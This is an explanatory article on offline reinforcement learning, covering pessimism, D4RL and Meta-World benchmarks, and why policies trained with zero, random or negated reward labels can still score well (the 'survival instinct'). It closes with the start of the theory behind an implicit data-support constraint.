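# Survival instinct in offline reinforcement learning, and how policies trained on corrupted data are tested

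## What are offline reinforcement learning, pessimism and data corruption?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions that maximise a numerical reward. In the usual, online form, the program acts, observes the outcome and uses the new experience to improve. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, from a fixed dataset of recorded decisions and outcomes, and nobody runs that policy until training is over. This suits problems where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medical treatment. Hospitals hold records of past treatments, but letting a partially trained program treat patients would be unacceptable.

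Evidence is mixed on how much offline reinforcement learning (RL) depends on the quality of its data, even though it learns only from recorded data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that offline RL can produce good policies even when every reward label is wrong. They attribute this to the algorithms' caution about unfamiliar actions, combined with helpful biases in the data. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, altered only 30% of the records, and several leading algorithms lost much of their performance. Some definitions are needed to explain why these results are compatible.

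### The hopper as a decision problem

The standard mathematical framework is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

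Take the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Its state is a list of numbers for the posture and motion of the body, its action is a set of torques at the joints, and a physics simulator supplies $P$. Li and colleagues give the reward for one time step as

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{alive}] + \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.001\,\lVert\tau\rVert^2 ,$$

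that is, one point for not having fallen, plus the forward speed, minus a small charge for the torque $\tau$. An episode ends early if the body drops too low, tilts too far or moves a joint too fast. The recorded step at which an episode ends in this way is a terminal transition. A hopper that stays up runs for 1,000 steps.

Formally, a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with a discount on later ones: $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting Li and colleagues use for the hopper, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ chooses every action after it. The values of successive steps obey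 the Bellman equation,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P,\; a' \sim \pi}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

Many offline algorithms train a neural network to satisfy some version of this equation and then shift the policy towards actions with a high $Q$.

An offline dataset is a collection of records $(s,a,r,s')$, each giving the state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The policy that collected the data, often a mixture of several, is the behaviour policy. The data support is the set of state-action pairs that have positive probability under the data distribution $\mu$. If a hopper dataset contains plenty of upright hopping but no recovery from a steep backward lean, the recovery lies outside the support.

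### Why unseen actions cause trouble

An algorithm learns from a record by comparing its current estimate $Q(s,a)$ with the target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$. The state $s'$ comes from the dataset, but the action $a'$ comes from the policy being trained, so the dataset may not include that action in that state.

Suppose the hopper is leaning forward in $s'$, and the dataset contains only gentle torques there, with values of about 50. For a violent torque that isn't in the dataset, the network's output is arbitrary, say 300. The policy shifts towards the violent torque because it favours actions with high values. The target for the previous step is then near 300 when it should be about 50, and each further update spreads the error one step earlier in the dataset. Levine and colleagues note that training never evaluates $Q$ at an unrecorded state, so during training these errors come only from unrecorded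 actions.

An online learner makes the same mistake but recovers from it. The hopper tries the violent torque and falls over, and the fall is added to the data as evidence against the estimate. An offline learner never gets that correction. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment that trained an ordinary online algorithm on fixed data from the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Its return rose at first, then dropped sharply as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the drop, so this was not ordinary overfitting. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the problem "extrapolation error" and proposes that a policy should visit states and actions similar to those in the data.

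Behaviour cloning (BC) is supervised learning of the recorded actions. It ignores the rewards and needs no $Q$, so it avoids bad value estimates. But a small mistake can carry the hopper into a posture that isn't in the data, where further mistakes are more likely. For an episode of $H$ steps and an error rate $\epsilon$ on states like those in the training data, Levine and colleagues cite a worst-case bound on the number of mistakes that grows with $H^2\epsilon$. If a teacher could also label the states that the learned policy reaches, the bound would grow only with $H\epsilon$. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the first bound is roughly a mistake at every step, and the second is roughly one mistake per episode.

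### Forms of pessimism

The usual answer to the missing correction is pessimism, which means giving low value to actions that the data cover poorly or that lead outside the data support. The simplest version bases the penalty on how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. PEVI, a method for problems small enough to list every state, subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is that count. The penalty for a pair with 4 records is five times the penalty for a pair with 100. The hopper's states are continuous and practically never repeat, so a pessimistic method for the hopper needs a substitute for the count.

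Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) penalises values directly by adding a term to the training loss that lowers $Q$ for actions the current policy favours and raises it for recorded actions. The inflated value of 300 in the example would shrink during training, because the data contains no record of that action to raise it again.

Ensemble methods train several $Q$-networks from different random starting weights. The networks' estimates tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so the spread of the estimates can serve as a measure of uncertainty.

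- EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic) uses the lowest estimate in the ensemble, and adds a loss term that keeps the networks from becoming too alike.
- MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients) trains each network on its own separate targets and judges an action by the mean estimate minus a multiple of the standard deviation. With a mean of 300, a standard deviation of 80 and a multiple of 4, the violent torque would be worth −20.

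Adversarial training produces its low estimate by training two networks, a critic and a policy, against each other. In ATAC (Adversarially Trained Actor Critic), the critic is trained to fit the recorded transitions reasonably well while giving the policy a low value relative to the recorded behaviour. The policy is then updated to increase its value under that critic. PSPI (Pessimistic Soft Policy Iteration) is similar, but its critic minimises the policy's value itself rather than its value relative to the recorded behaviour. Both methods are provably pessimistic, which matters for the theory of the survival instinct.

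Another family of methods keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, and the results depend heavily on what "close" means. If the behaviour policy chose its torques uniformly at random, requiring the learned policy to match the recorded frequencies would force it to act almost at random too, while requiring it only to stay within the support would let it pick the best recorded torque every time. Levine and colleagues argue for the support constraint for this reason. They also distinguish a limit on each action from a penalty built into the reward or the value. Through the Bellman equation, the penalty also discourages actions that seem ordinary now but lead to unfamiliar states later.

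Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) stays close to the data by never evaluating an action outside the dataset. It fits $V(s)$ to the values of the recorded actions with an asymmetric squared error. At a setting of 0.9, this error penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so $V$ settles near the value of the better recorded actions. The policy then learns by a selective form of behaviour cloning that weights each recorded action by $\exp(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s)))$. At $\beta = 3$, an action whose value is one point above $V$ gets about 20 times the weight of an action whose value equals $V$.

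The Decision Transformer (DT) is a sequence model, like a language model. It predicts the next action from recent states and actions and a number specifying the return still to be collected. Li and colleagues included it as an unconventional case with no notion of pessimism, although it is trained, like BC, to reproduce recorded actions.

Researchers define pessimism differently. Yang and colleagues use "pessimism-based" only for methods such as CQL, EDAC and MSG, and class IQL as a policy-constraint method. Li and colleagues count both approaches as pessimism, though they describe IQL as having no *explicit* pessimism. The broader definition is the relevant one when rewards are wrong, because either approach can keep a policy close to its data. The degree of pessimism can also vary. Li and colleagues tested ATAC, PSPI and CQL with four values of the coefficient that controls it, from 0.1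 to 100.

### D4RL and the normalised score

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a suite of datasets with matching simulators that became the field's common benchmark. Researchers train a policy using only the dataset, then run it in the simulator and add up its rewards. They need the simulator because the policy may take actions that are not in the dataset, so they cannot reliably evaluate it from the dataset alone.

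The hopper has five standard datasets. Li and colleagues report the episode lengths below, which give a rough idea of how well the recorded robots did.

| Dataset | Who collected the data | Mean hopper episode (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| random | a randomly initialised policy | 22 |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped early | 457 |
| medium-replay | all the policies along the way to the medium level | 197 |
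| medium-expert | equal parts expert and less skilled data | 622 |
| expert | a near-optimal policy | 973 |

Two other robots come with the same five datasets. The walker2d has two legs and, like the hopper, its episode ends when it falls. The halfcheetah's episodes never end early, so all its recordings last 1,000 steps.

Rewards differ in scale from task to task, and papers therefore report a normalised score,

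$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where $R$ is the policy's average return and the other two terms are fixed reference returns for a random and an expert policy. If the random policy earned 0 and the expert 3,000, a return of 1,500 would score 50. A policy can score above 100 by beating the reference expert, or below 0. For the hopper the score mixes two achievements. A robot that stood still for a whole episode would collect close to 1,000 points from the "alive" term without going anywhere, which is why episode length is worth reading next to the score.

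Scores from different dataset collections are not always comparable. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes D4RL as still the default benchmark, but D4RL's datasets depend on simulator software that nobody maintains any more. Minari's newer locomotion datasets use the same scoring formula with different reference policies. The new expert earns 1.49 times the return of D4RL's expert on walker2d and 1.34 times on halfcheetah, so a score of 100 is harder to reach. The dataset labels have also changed in meaning. Behaviour cloning scores 94.5 on Minari's "medium" hopper data, which should not be compared with a result on D4RL's dataset of nearly the same name.

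### Four things called corruption

Work on "robust" offline RL covers several quite different experiments, and a result from one says little about another.

Li and colleagues replaced the reward in every record and left the states, actions and next states unchanged. The wrong rewards were zero for every record, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. For the hopper, the reversed reward penalizes the robot for staying up and moving forward. The recorded movements are still accurate, and the data still cover the same states and actions.

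Yang and colleagues instead altered the state, action, reward or next state in a fraction of the records. In their basic test, they sampled 30% of the transitions (the corruption rate) and added random noise at a scale of one standard deviation (the corruption scale). Changing the next state is called dynamics corruption, because the record then shows the hopper's torque leading to a posture that it did not lead to. Adversarial corruption replaces the random noise with alterations chosen to do as much harm as possible. Fewer records change than in the wrong-reward experiments, but the changes can put movements into the dataset that never took place.

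A dataset can also look messy because a clumsy policy collected it. For Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer, Li and colleagues recorded 10 trajectories per task from a scripted controller and 100 more from the same controller with random noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to its actions. These records are accurate, because the arm made the noisy movements and the recorded next states followed from them. Adding the same noise to the recorded actions afterward would also produce a dataset with "noisy actions", but that dataset would be corrupted, because each record would pair a real outcome with a movement that did not cause it.

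The last experiment leaves the training data clean and disturbs the policy's inputs at test time, for instance by shifting the hopper's sensor readings by a limited amount. Much of the earlier literature on robust offline RL is about this kind of disturbance. It is a separate problem from learning on corrupted data, so a policy that tolerates sensor errors may still have learned the wrong behavior from bad records.

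## What happens when every reward label is wrong?

An offline RL policy trained with a wrong reward on every record can score higher than one trained on the true rewards, or well below one that simply imitates the data. The outcome depends mostly on the dataset and less on the algorithm. Some published scores also depend on how the researchers tuned the algorithms and treated the records in which a robot fell.

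### Zero and constant rewards

The first observation came from research on learning rewards from people. In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) proposed showing a person pairs of short clips from an offline dataset, asking which was better, fitting a reward function to the answers and running offline RL with it. To test such a method, researchers need a benchmark on which a bad reward function produces a bad policy. Shin et al. therefore checked D4RL by replacing every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward. On many of the datasets, the resulting policies did about as well as those trained on the original rewards.

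*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), the full version of the study, reports raw returns for the algorithm Advantage Weighted Regression (AWR), averaged over three training runs. These are not comparable with normalised scores. On halfcheetah-medium, AWR earned 4,096 with the true reward, 3,984 with the constant and 3,898 with zero. On hopper-medium, it earned 1,152, 1,193 and 964. Returns fell much further on a maze task in which a ball has to roll to a fixed target but the data show it travelling between random points. There, AWR earned 134.6 with the true reward, 30.5 with the constant and 34.5 with zero.

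AWR, like IQL, is a form of BC that gives more weight to recorded actions with better outcomes. If every reward is zero, no outcome is better than any other, so all actions get the same weight. Shin and colleagues show that AWR then reduces to ordinary BC. A good result from AWR with zero rewards therefore mainly means that the data were worth imitating.

They also conclude that datasets made up only of expert behaviour need no reward information, but their AWR results support this only weakly. On halfcheetah-expert, AWR scored 468 with the true reward and 493 with zero reward, both less than a seventh of its score on the medium data. Because both policies were poor, their similar scores are little evidence of how an expert-level policy would respond to a missing reward.

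### Random and negated rewards

In 2023, Li and colleagues ran a much larger and harsher test, unaware of this earlier work until after they had submitted their paper. They trained ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and the Decision Transformer (DT) on 15 D4RL datasets (five each for the hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah) and 15 Meta-World datasets. Each algorithm learned from the true rewards and from the zero, random and negated ones. Zero and random rewards carry no information about the task, while negated rewards rank the recorded behaviour in reverse.

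Each reported result is an average over ten training runs with different random seeds, each tested on 50 episodes. The paper's tallies add up to about 16,300 trained agents, including 6,600 used only to choose settings for the D4RL and Meta-World experiments.

The normalised scores below are for ATAC on three D4RL datasets. The "recorded data" column gives the score of the trajectories in each dataset.

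| Dataset | Recorded data | BC | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On hopper-medium, policies trained with each wrong reward scored about 7 to 9 points higher than those trained with the true one, and roughly 40 points higher than BC. The standard errors are 1.5 points or less, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain these gaps. On hopper-medium-replay, the wrong rewards lowered scores by 24 to 53 points, although ATAC still scored well above BC even with the negated reward. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, policies trained with any of the three wrong rewards scored more than 20 points below BC.

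### Which datasets tolerate wrong rewards

Hopper-medium has a strong length bias, meaning that its longer trajectories are the better ones. A hopper's recording stops when it falls, and in this dataset the score of a trajectory is almost proportional to its length. A policy that manages to keep going the way the longest recordings do will therefore also score well, whatever the labels say. (Why a pessimistic algorithm would keep going is the subject of the next section.)

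The medium-replay data come from many different policies and contain more ways of staying upright, including some that are useless for the task. On hopper-medium-replay, PSPI with the negated reward scored 31.0 with almost no variation between seeds, and its hopper never fell. The negated reward penalises forward speed, so the hopper most likely learned to stand still. With the true reward, PSPI scored 101.4 on the same dataset. Li and colleagues conclude that diverse data can hurt when good rewards are unavailable, which goes against the common advice to collect data as broadly as possible.

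Halfcheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality. Half of the medium-expert dataset comes from an expert policy and half from a slower one. With the negated reward, ATAC scored 41.0, PSPI 42.2, IQL 37.9 and CQL 42.4. The episodes in the separate halfcheetah-medium dataset score 40.7 on average. All four algorithms seem to have learned from the slower half of the data, which the negated reward favours. Even so, none did much worse than the slower policy, presumably because the data contained nothing much worse to learn.

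The zero reward gave less consistent results on the same dataset. ATAC scored 46.4, IQL 56.5 and CQL 81.2, which is higher than the 75.2 CQL reached with the true reward. Neither the labels nor the trajectory lengths favor either half of the data, so which half is followed seems to depend on the details of the algorithm.

Expert data are the easy case because all the recordings are good, so any policy that stays near them is good as well. On halfcheetah-expert, ATAC scored 94.0 with the true reward and between 92.4 and 93.1 with the wrong ones, close to BC's 92.9. The halfcheetah-random dataset, by contrast, contains almost no useful running. On that dataset, CQL scored 30.7 with the true reward and at most 1.0 with the wrong ones.

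The results also differ by algorithm. PSPI behaves much like ATAC. The labels barely affect DT's scores on most datasets, and on hopper-medium it scored between 62.4 and 63.5 under all four rewards. IQL often scores close to BC, and CQL has the most failures. On walker2d-medium, CQL dropped from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero reward. This drop may not show that CQL needs the true reward, because the comparison changes more than the reward.

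### The missing falls

For the hopper and the walker2d, Li and colleagues removed the terminal transitions, in which the robot falls, from every dataset with wrong rewards but kept them in the datasets with true rewards. They did this partly because a recorded fall belongs to the data support, so an algorithm that only tries to stay within the support can still let the robot fall. They also did it because D4RL stores a placeholder instead of a real next state when an episode ends in a fall.

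Terminal transitions also affect learning. A fall ends the episode, so its target is just the recorded reward, with no estimate of future rewards. Without these fixed targets, errors in the estimates are less constrained.

Li and colleagues also trained ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL with the true reward and no terminal transitions, to separate the effects of the two changes. The results below are for walker2d-medium, where BC scores 68.1.

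| Algorithm | True reward, falls kept | True reward, falls removed | Zero, falls removed | Random, falls removed | Negated, falls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 77.5 |
| IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |

CQL's score drops to 2.1 even with correct rewards, so zero rewards alone can't explain its score of 2.0. Its score also dropped with correct rewards on other datasets. On hopper-expert, it fell from 101.2 to 0.6 when the terminal transitions were removed.

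With every wrong reward, IQL scores below its usual 78.4 but 14 to 33 points above the 39.3 it reaches with the correct rewards on the same edited data. Li and colleagues suggest that IQL and CQL become unstable without terminal signals. Both algorithms compute their targets from a slowly updated copy of the value network, which can go wrong when nothing anchors the values. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They did rule out one alternative for CQL by giving it the same number of network layers and the same type of policy as ATAC. It still scored 5.0 or less on walker2d-medium with zero and random rewards.

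ATAC and PSPI mostly keep their scores when the falls are removed, so the effect of the reward is easier to see in their results. Hopper-random is an exception for ATAC, which scored only 5.6 there with the true reward and 30.5 with the negated one. Removing the falls raises the true-reward score to 18.8, with a standard error of 4.5. The scores for the zero reward (22.6) and the random reward (18.4) are then within the margin of error of the true-reward score. Only the negated reward remains clearly ahead, but its 30.5 is close to the 31.0 of PSPI's apparently stationary hopper, so ATAC's hopper may also be standing still.

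The edit makes less difference on hopper-medium, where it raises the true-reward score from 84.8 to 88.1 and the wrong rewards still give slightly higher scores. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC scores 99.4 with the true reward and no falls, which confirms that the labels cause the large losses in that row of the first table.

If the edited data are the baseline for hopper and walker2d, ATAC's worst wrong-reward score is within ten points of its true-reward score on nine of the 15 D4RL datasets. That count somewhat overstates ATAC's robustness to wrong rewards, because three of the nine are "random" datasets, on two of which ATAC scores below 7 with any reward, and another three are expert datasets on which BC does equally well. The results on hopper-medium and hopper-medium-expert are more impressive, because ATAC far exceeds BC on both without correct labels.

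The results tables don't include a test of wrong rewards with the falls left in the data. This would be a hard test for the negated reward in particular. A fall ends the episode, and with it the penalties for staying up, so an algorithm trained on data that includes falls might learn that falling early is the best available option.

### Robot-arm tasks

The Meta-World experiments test whether the effect extends to tasks in which the robot should finish quickly. The researchers evaluated every policy on 50 goals that did not appear in training. BC's published success rates average 71% over the 15 tasks.

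| Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| PSPI | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| IQL | 69% | 70% | 56% |
| CQL | 48% | 43% | 42% |
| DT | 59% | 59% | 60% |

On average, ATAC performs almost as well with negated rewards as with correct ones. But even with correct rewards it barely outperforms BC on average, so a wrong reward could do little damage on these tasks. The results on individual tasks are more informative. For inserting a peg into a hole, BC succeeds 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeds 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with a zero reward and 92% with the negated reward. For reaching a target position, BC succeeds 59% of the time and ATAC stays above 80% with every reward.

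In the hand-insert task, however, ATAC drops from 80% with the true reward to 36% with zero reward, though it reaches 61% with the negated reward. IQL's peg insertion falls from 60% to 11% when the reward is negated. Even with the true reward, ATAC does worse than BC at opening a drawer, picking from a bin and closing a box, which Li and colleagues suspect is due to overfitting or optimisation errors.

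The successes are surprising because the wrong labels give failed attempts more total reward than successful ones. A failed attempt runs for the full 500 steps, while a successful one stops at the goal. With random rewards averaging 0.5 per step, a failed attempt collects about 250 points before discounting and a success after 100 steps collects about 50, so an algorithm that simply maximised the labels would learn to avoid the goal.

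Although none of the rewards are correct, the datasets still mark every successful trajectory. Li and colleagues changed the Meta-World environment so that an episode ends when the arm reaches the goal, and the last record carries a terminal flag. In the original environment, every trajectory lasts 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds, and they acknowledge that data collected that way would generally lack the helpful bias.

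For the hopper and the walker2d, the researchers did the opposite and removed the terminal records, because those records showed failures. Both decisions follow from the same theory, which treats a terminal state as a place where the agent can stay forever. Both also put knowledge of the task into the data, even though every reward label is wrong, because someone had to know that a fall was bad and that reaching the goal was good. Such knowledge is often easier to obtain than a full reward function, and a real dataset may already include it, since operators tend to stop a robot before it breaks something.

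### Tuning with the true score

True rewards also entered the experiment through the choice of settings. ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL each have one or two settings that affect how pessimistic they are. For each dataset and reward label, Li and colleagues tried up to four combinations of these settings, with two training runs per combination on D4RL and three on Meta-World. They then trained ten new agents with the best-performing combination. On D4RL, this was the one with the highest normalised score, which the simulator computes from the true reward.

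The learning algorithm was trained only on wrong rewards, but the people choosing its settings could see the correct ones. Someone with only wrong labels and no simulator to provide correct rewards could not choose settings this way. The settings for the baseline with true rewards were chosen the same way, so the comparison between labels is fair in that respect. However, the absolute scores with wrong rewards are probably higher than a practitioner could expect.

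It is hard to tell how much higher, because the paper lists the selected settings and their scores but not the scores of the rejected ones. For ATAC, the relevant setting is a coefficient $\beta$ on the critic's error in fitting the recorded transitions, and a smaller $\beta$ gives more weight to pessimism. With the negated reward, the smallest available value, 0.1, scored best on 11 of the 15 D4RL datasets, compared with four for the true reward. A rule such as "use maximum pessimism if you distrust the labels" would have found most of the settings selected with the negated reward, without access to the true score. With the zero reward, the selected values range from 0.1 to 100 with no obvious pattern. Either tuning mattered a great deal there, or it hardly mattered and the best value was mostly chance.

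Chance played some part. PSPI with random rewards averaged 101.1 on hopper-medium-expert during tuning, but ten new agents with the same setting averaged 58.8. Li and colleagues attributed the gap to the small number of tuning runs. They reported the new agents' average, so the lucky tuning runs did not inflate the published score.

The DT offers a partial check because it has no pessimism setting and was not tuned. On hopper-medium-replay it scored 84.0 with the true reward and between 60.7 and 68.8 with the wrong ones, far above BC's 26.7. Good performance with wrong labels therefore doesn't always require tuning on the true score. But the DT works so differently from the other four algorithms that we can't infer from its results how ATAC or PSPI would have done with settings chosen without the true score.

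### Later use of the finding

Researchers who learn rewards from human comparisons have treated the finding as a defect in the benchmark. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, cites Shin and colleagues and Li and colleagues for the problem that D4RL scores can be high even when the rewards are wrong. If a policy trained with zero reward already does well on the hopper task, a high hopper score is no evidence that a method has learned what people want. The paper evaluates its method on other medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, with 500, 1,000 or more human-style comparisons. Earlier datasets designed with the survival instinct in mind had been evaluated with 100 or fewer.

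Shin and colleagues had dealt with the problem by selecting tasks. They measured how much of the true reward's advantage disappears when a trivial reward replaces it, and kept the tasks that scored above 20%. The two mazes scored about 87%, and most of the hopper datasets scored zero. The researchers also built new tasks whose goal differs from anything in the recordings, such as circling a maze when the data show only trips between random points. Imitation alone can't solve such a task, so success depends partly on the learned reward.

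The 2023 experiments did not test image observations or model-based algorithms. All the D4RL and Meta-World policies worked from compact numerical descriptions of the robot and its surroundings, and Li and colleagues leave image observations for future work. Model-based algorithms first learn to predict the environment, then use those predictions to train a policy. Li and colleagues' theory covers several of these algorithms, but they trained agents only with methods that learn directly from the recorded data.

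## Why can a policy behave well without the right reward?

Li and colleagues explain the results with two conditions, both of which must hold. First, pessimism gives the learned policy an incentive, which they call the survival instinct, to stay within the data support over the long term. Second, the dataset has a positive data bias, meaning that policies that stay within its support also do well on the true task. They illustrate both conditions with a navigation problem small enough to work through by hand.

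### A key, some lava and 500 recordings

An agent moves around a five-by-five grid by stepping forward or turning. It earns 1 point for reaching a key, loses 1 for touching lava and loses 0.01 for any other action. An episode lasts 20 steps, and an agent that reaches the key stays there until the end.

The dataset has 500 episodes. In 100, the agent follows one optimal route to the key, and in the other 400 it follows a single route into the lava. Li and colleagues ended each episode when the agent touched lava, so only the successful episodes run for the full 20 steps. This gives the grid world the same kind of length bias as hopper-medium.

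Behaviour cloning, which here means taking the most frequent recorded action in each state, goes into the lava and returns −1.19. PEVI, the pessimistic method based on counts, reaches the key and returns 0.92, the best possible result. It gets the same 0.92 with the true, zero, random and negated rewards.

PEVI computes values backwards from the last step. A recorded action's value is its average reward plus the value of what follows, minus a penalty of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, where $n is the action's number of records. An action with no record at that step gets a floor value, set below the worst possible return. The recordings stop at the lava, so every action from there gets the floor value.

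Suppose $\beta = 1$, all labels are zero and the lava route reaches the lava on its fourth step. With 16 steps left, the floor is −17. Each of the four recorded steps subtracts $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, so the lava route is worth −17.2. Each of the key route's 20 steps subtracts $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so that route is worth −2, about 15 more than the lava route. Negating the true reward shifts the comparison towards the lava route by only about 2, so the key route is still worth much more.

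This example shows that the mechanism can work, but not how common it is. Li and colleagues built the length bias into the data and added the adjustable floor to PEVI themselves. The comparison also puts behaviour cloning at a disadvantage, because a version that sampled actions in proportion to their frequency would take the key route about one time in five.

### Walking or falling

A smaller example shows how low the floor has to be. A robot can walk or fall, the discount factor is 0.9, and the dataset contains only walking. The true reward for walking is 1 per step, so the negated reward is $-1$ per step. Walking forever is then worth $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$.

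Falling gives an immediate reward of 0 but takes the robot to a state outside the data. In Li and colleagues' experiments, ATAC and PSPI use a value floor of $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\min(-1, \tilde r_{\min})$, where $\tilde r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward label. In this example the floor is −20. If the critic lowers the unknown state's value to that floor, falling is worth $0.9 \times (-20) = -18$, so the robot keeps walking even though the labels penalise every step.

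| Labels and data | Walk forever | Fall now | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward, floor −20 | 0 | −18 | walk |
| −1 per step, floor −20 | −10 | −18 | walk |
| −1 per step, fall recorded as a terminal state worth 0 | −10 | 0 | fall |
| −3 per step, floor still −20 | −30 | −18 | fall |
| −3 per step, floor rescaled to −60 | −30 | −54 | walk |

The third row quantifies Li and colleagues' reason for removing the recorded falls. The last two rows show that the size of the floor matters only relative to the size of the rewards. ATAC and PSPI automatically lower the floor when the worst label drops.

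Discounting weakens the penalty for leaving the data when the exit is many steps away. Suppose the data also contain a detour on which the wrong labels give 1 point per step for four steps before the recording stops. The detour is worth $3.44 - 0.9^4 \times 20 \approx -9.7$, slightly better than the −10 for walking. A three-step detour would be worth −11.9, which is worse than walking.

The same arithmetic helps explain the robot-arm results, where a failed attempt runs for 500 steps and collects more wrong reward than a quick success. Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.998 for these tasks, which sets the floor at −1,000. With random labels averaging 0.5, a failed attempt earns about 158 discounted points, but the floor after the time-out subtracts about 367. A success after 100 steps earns about 45 and ends in a terminal state worth 0, so it scores higher. At a discount factor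 of 0.99, the failed attempt would score higher, at about 48 against 32, because the penalty after 500 steps would be discounted almost to zero. This fits Li and colleagues' remark that an algorithm has to plan over a long horizon to succeed on these tasks.

### The hidden constraint

The general theory says that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained decision problem, although its code contains no such constraint:

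$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}(d_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c_\mu}(d_0) \le 0, \qquad c_\mu(s,a) = \mathbb{1}[\mu(s,a)=0].$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data, whether or not it is correct, and $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The cost $c_\mu$ is 1 for a state-action pair outside the support and 0 inside it. $V^\pi_{c_\mu}$ is the expected discounted number of steps outside the support, which is zero only if the policy never leaves. The algorithm maximises the recorded reward among the policies that stay inside the support.

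Behaviour cloning has no equivalent of this constraint. In the grid world, the data include every action on the way to the lava, so a cloned policy lacks actions to copy only once the recording stops. The same problem would arise with logs from a robot whose operator steps in before each accident, because a policy could copy the recorded actions up to the intervention and then have nothing to copy. A pessimistic value function assigns a low value to that point, and the Bellman equation carries the low value back to the earlier choice that led there. Li and colleagues note that behaviour cloning needs a stronger condition, such as data consisting of complete trajectories with no interventions or time-outs.

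The constrained problem has a good solution only if the data contain one. Li and colleagues therefore assume single-policy concentrability,

$$\sup_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} < \infty,$$

where $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that an optimal policy $\pi^*$ spends on each pair. If a pair accounts for 10% of the optimal policy's time and 0.1% of the data, the ratio is 100, which is acceptable. If the pair never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite and the assumption fails.

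This is a much weaker requirement than good coverage of every possible policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of the theory, explains the difference with a choice between slot machines. Picking the machine with the highest average recorded payout is risky unless every machine has enough records, since a bad machine with few records can look good by luck. But picking the one with the highest lower confidence bound requires plenty of records only for a good machine.

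### How pessimism produces the constraint

The proof relies on a property that Li and colleagues call admissibility. It is defined over all reward functions that match the labels on the data and take any value between $-R$ and 1 elsewhere. These functions all fit the data equally well. An algorithm is $R$-admissible if, with high probability, its learned policy $\hat\pi$ does as well as any well-covered policy under every one of them, up to an error $\mathcal{E}$ that goes to zero as the dataset grows.

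One of these reward functions is $r^\dagger = \tilde r - \lambda c_\mu$, which subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for every step outside the support. It belongs to the set because it matches the labels inside the support, provided $R$ is at least $\lambda + 1$. Let $\pi^\dagger$ be the best policy that never leaves the support. It never pays the penalty, so admissibility gives

$$V^{\pi^\dagger}_{\tilde r}(d_0) - V^{\hat\pi}_{\tilde r}(d_0) + \lambda V^{\hat\pi}_{c_\mu}(d_0) \le \mathcal{E}.$$

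The penalty term can't be negative, so $\hat\pi$ earns at least as much recorded reward as $\pi^\dagger$, up to the error. Leaving the support can't gain more than $2/(1-\gamma)$ either, because the labels lie between −1 and 1. Rearranging gives

$$V^{\hat\pi}_{c_\mu}(d_0) \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\mathcal{E} + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

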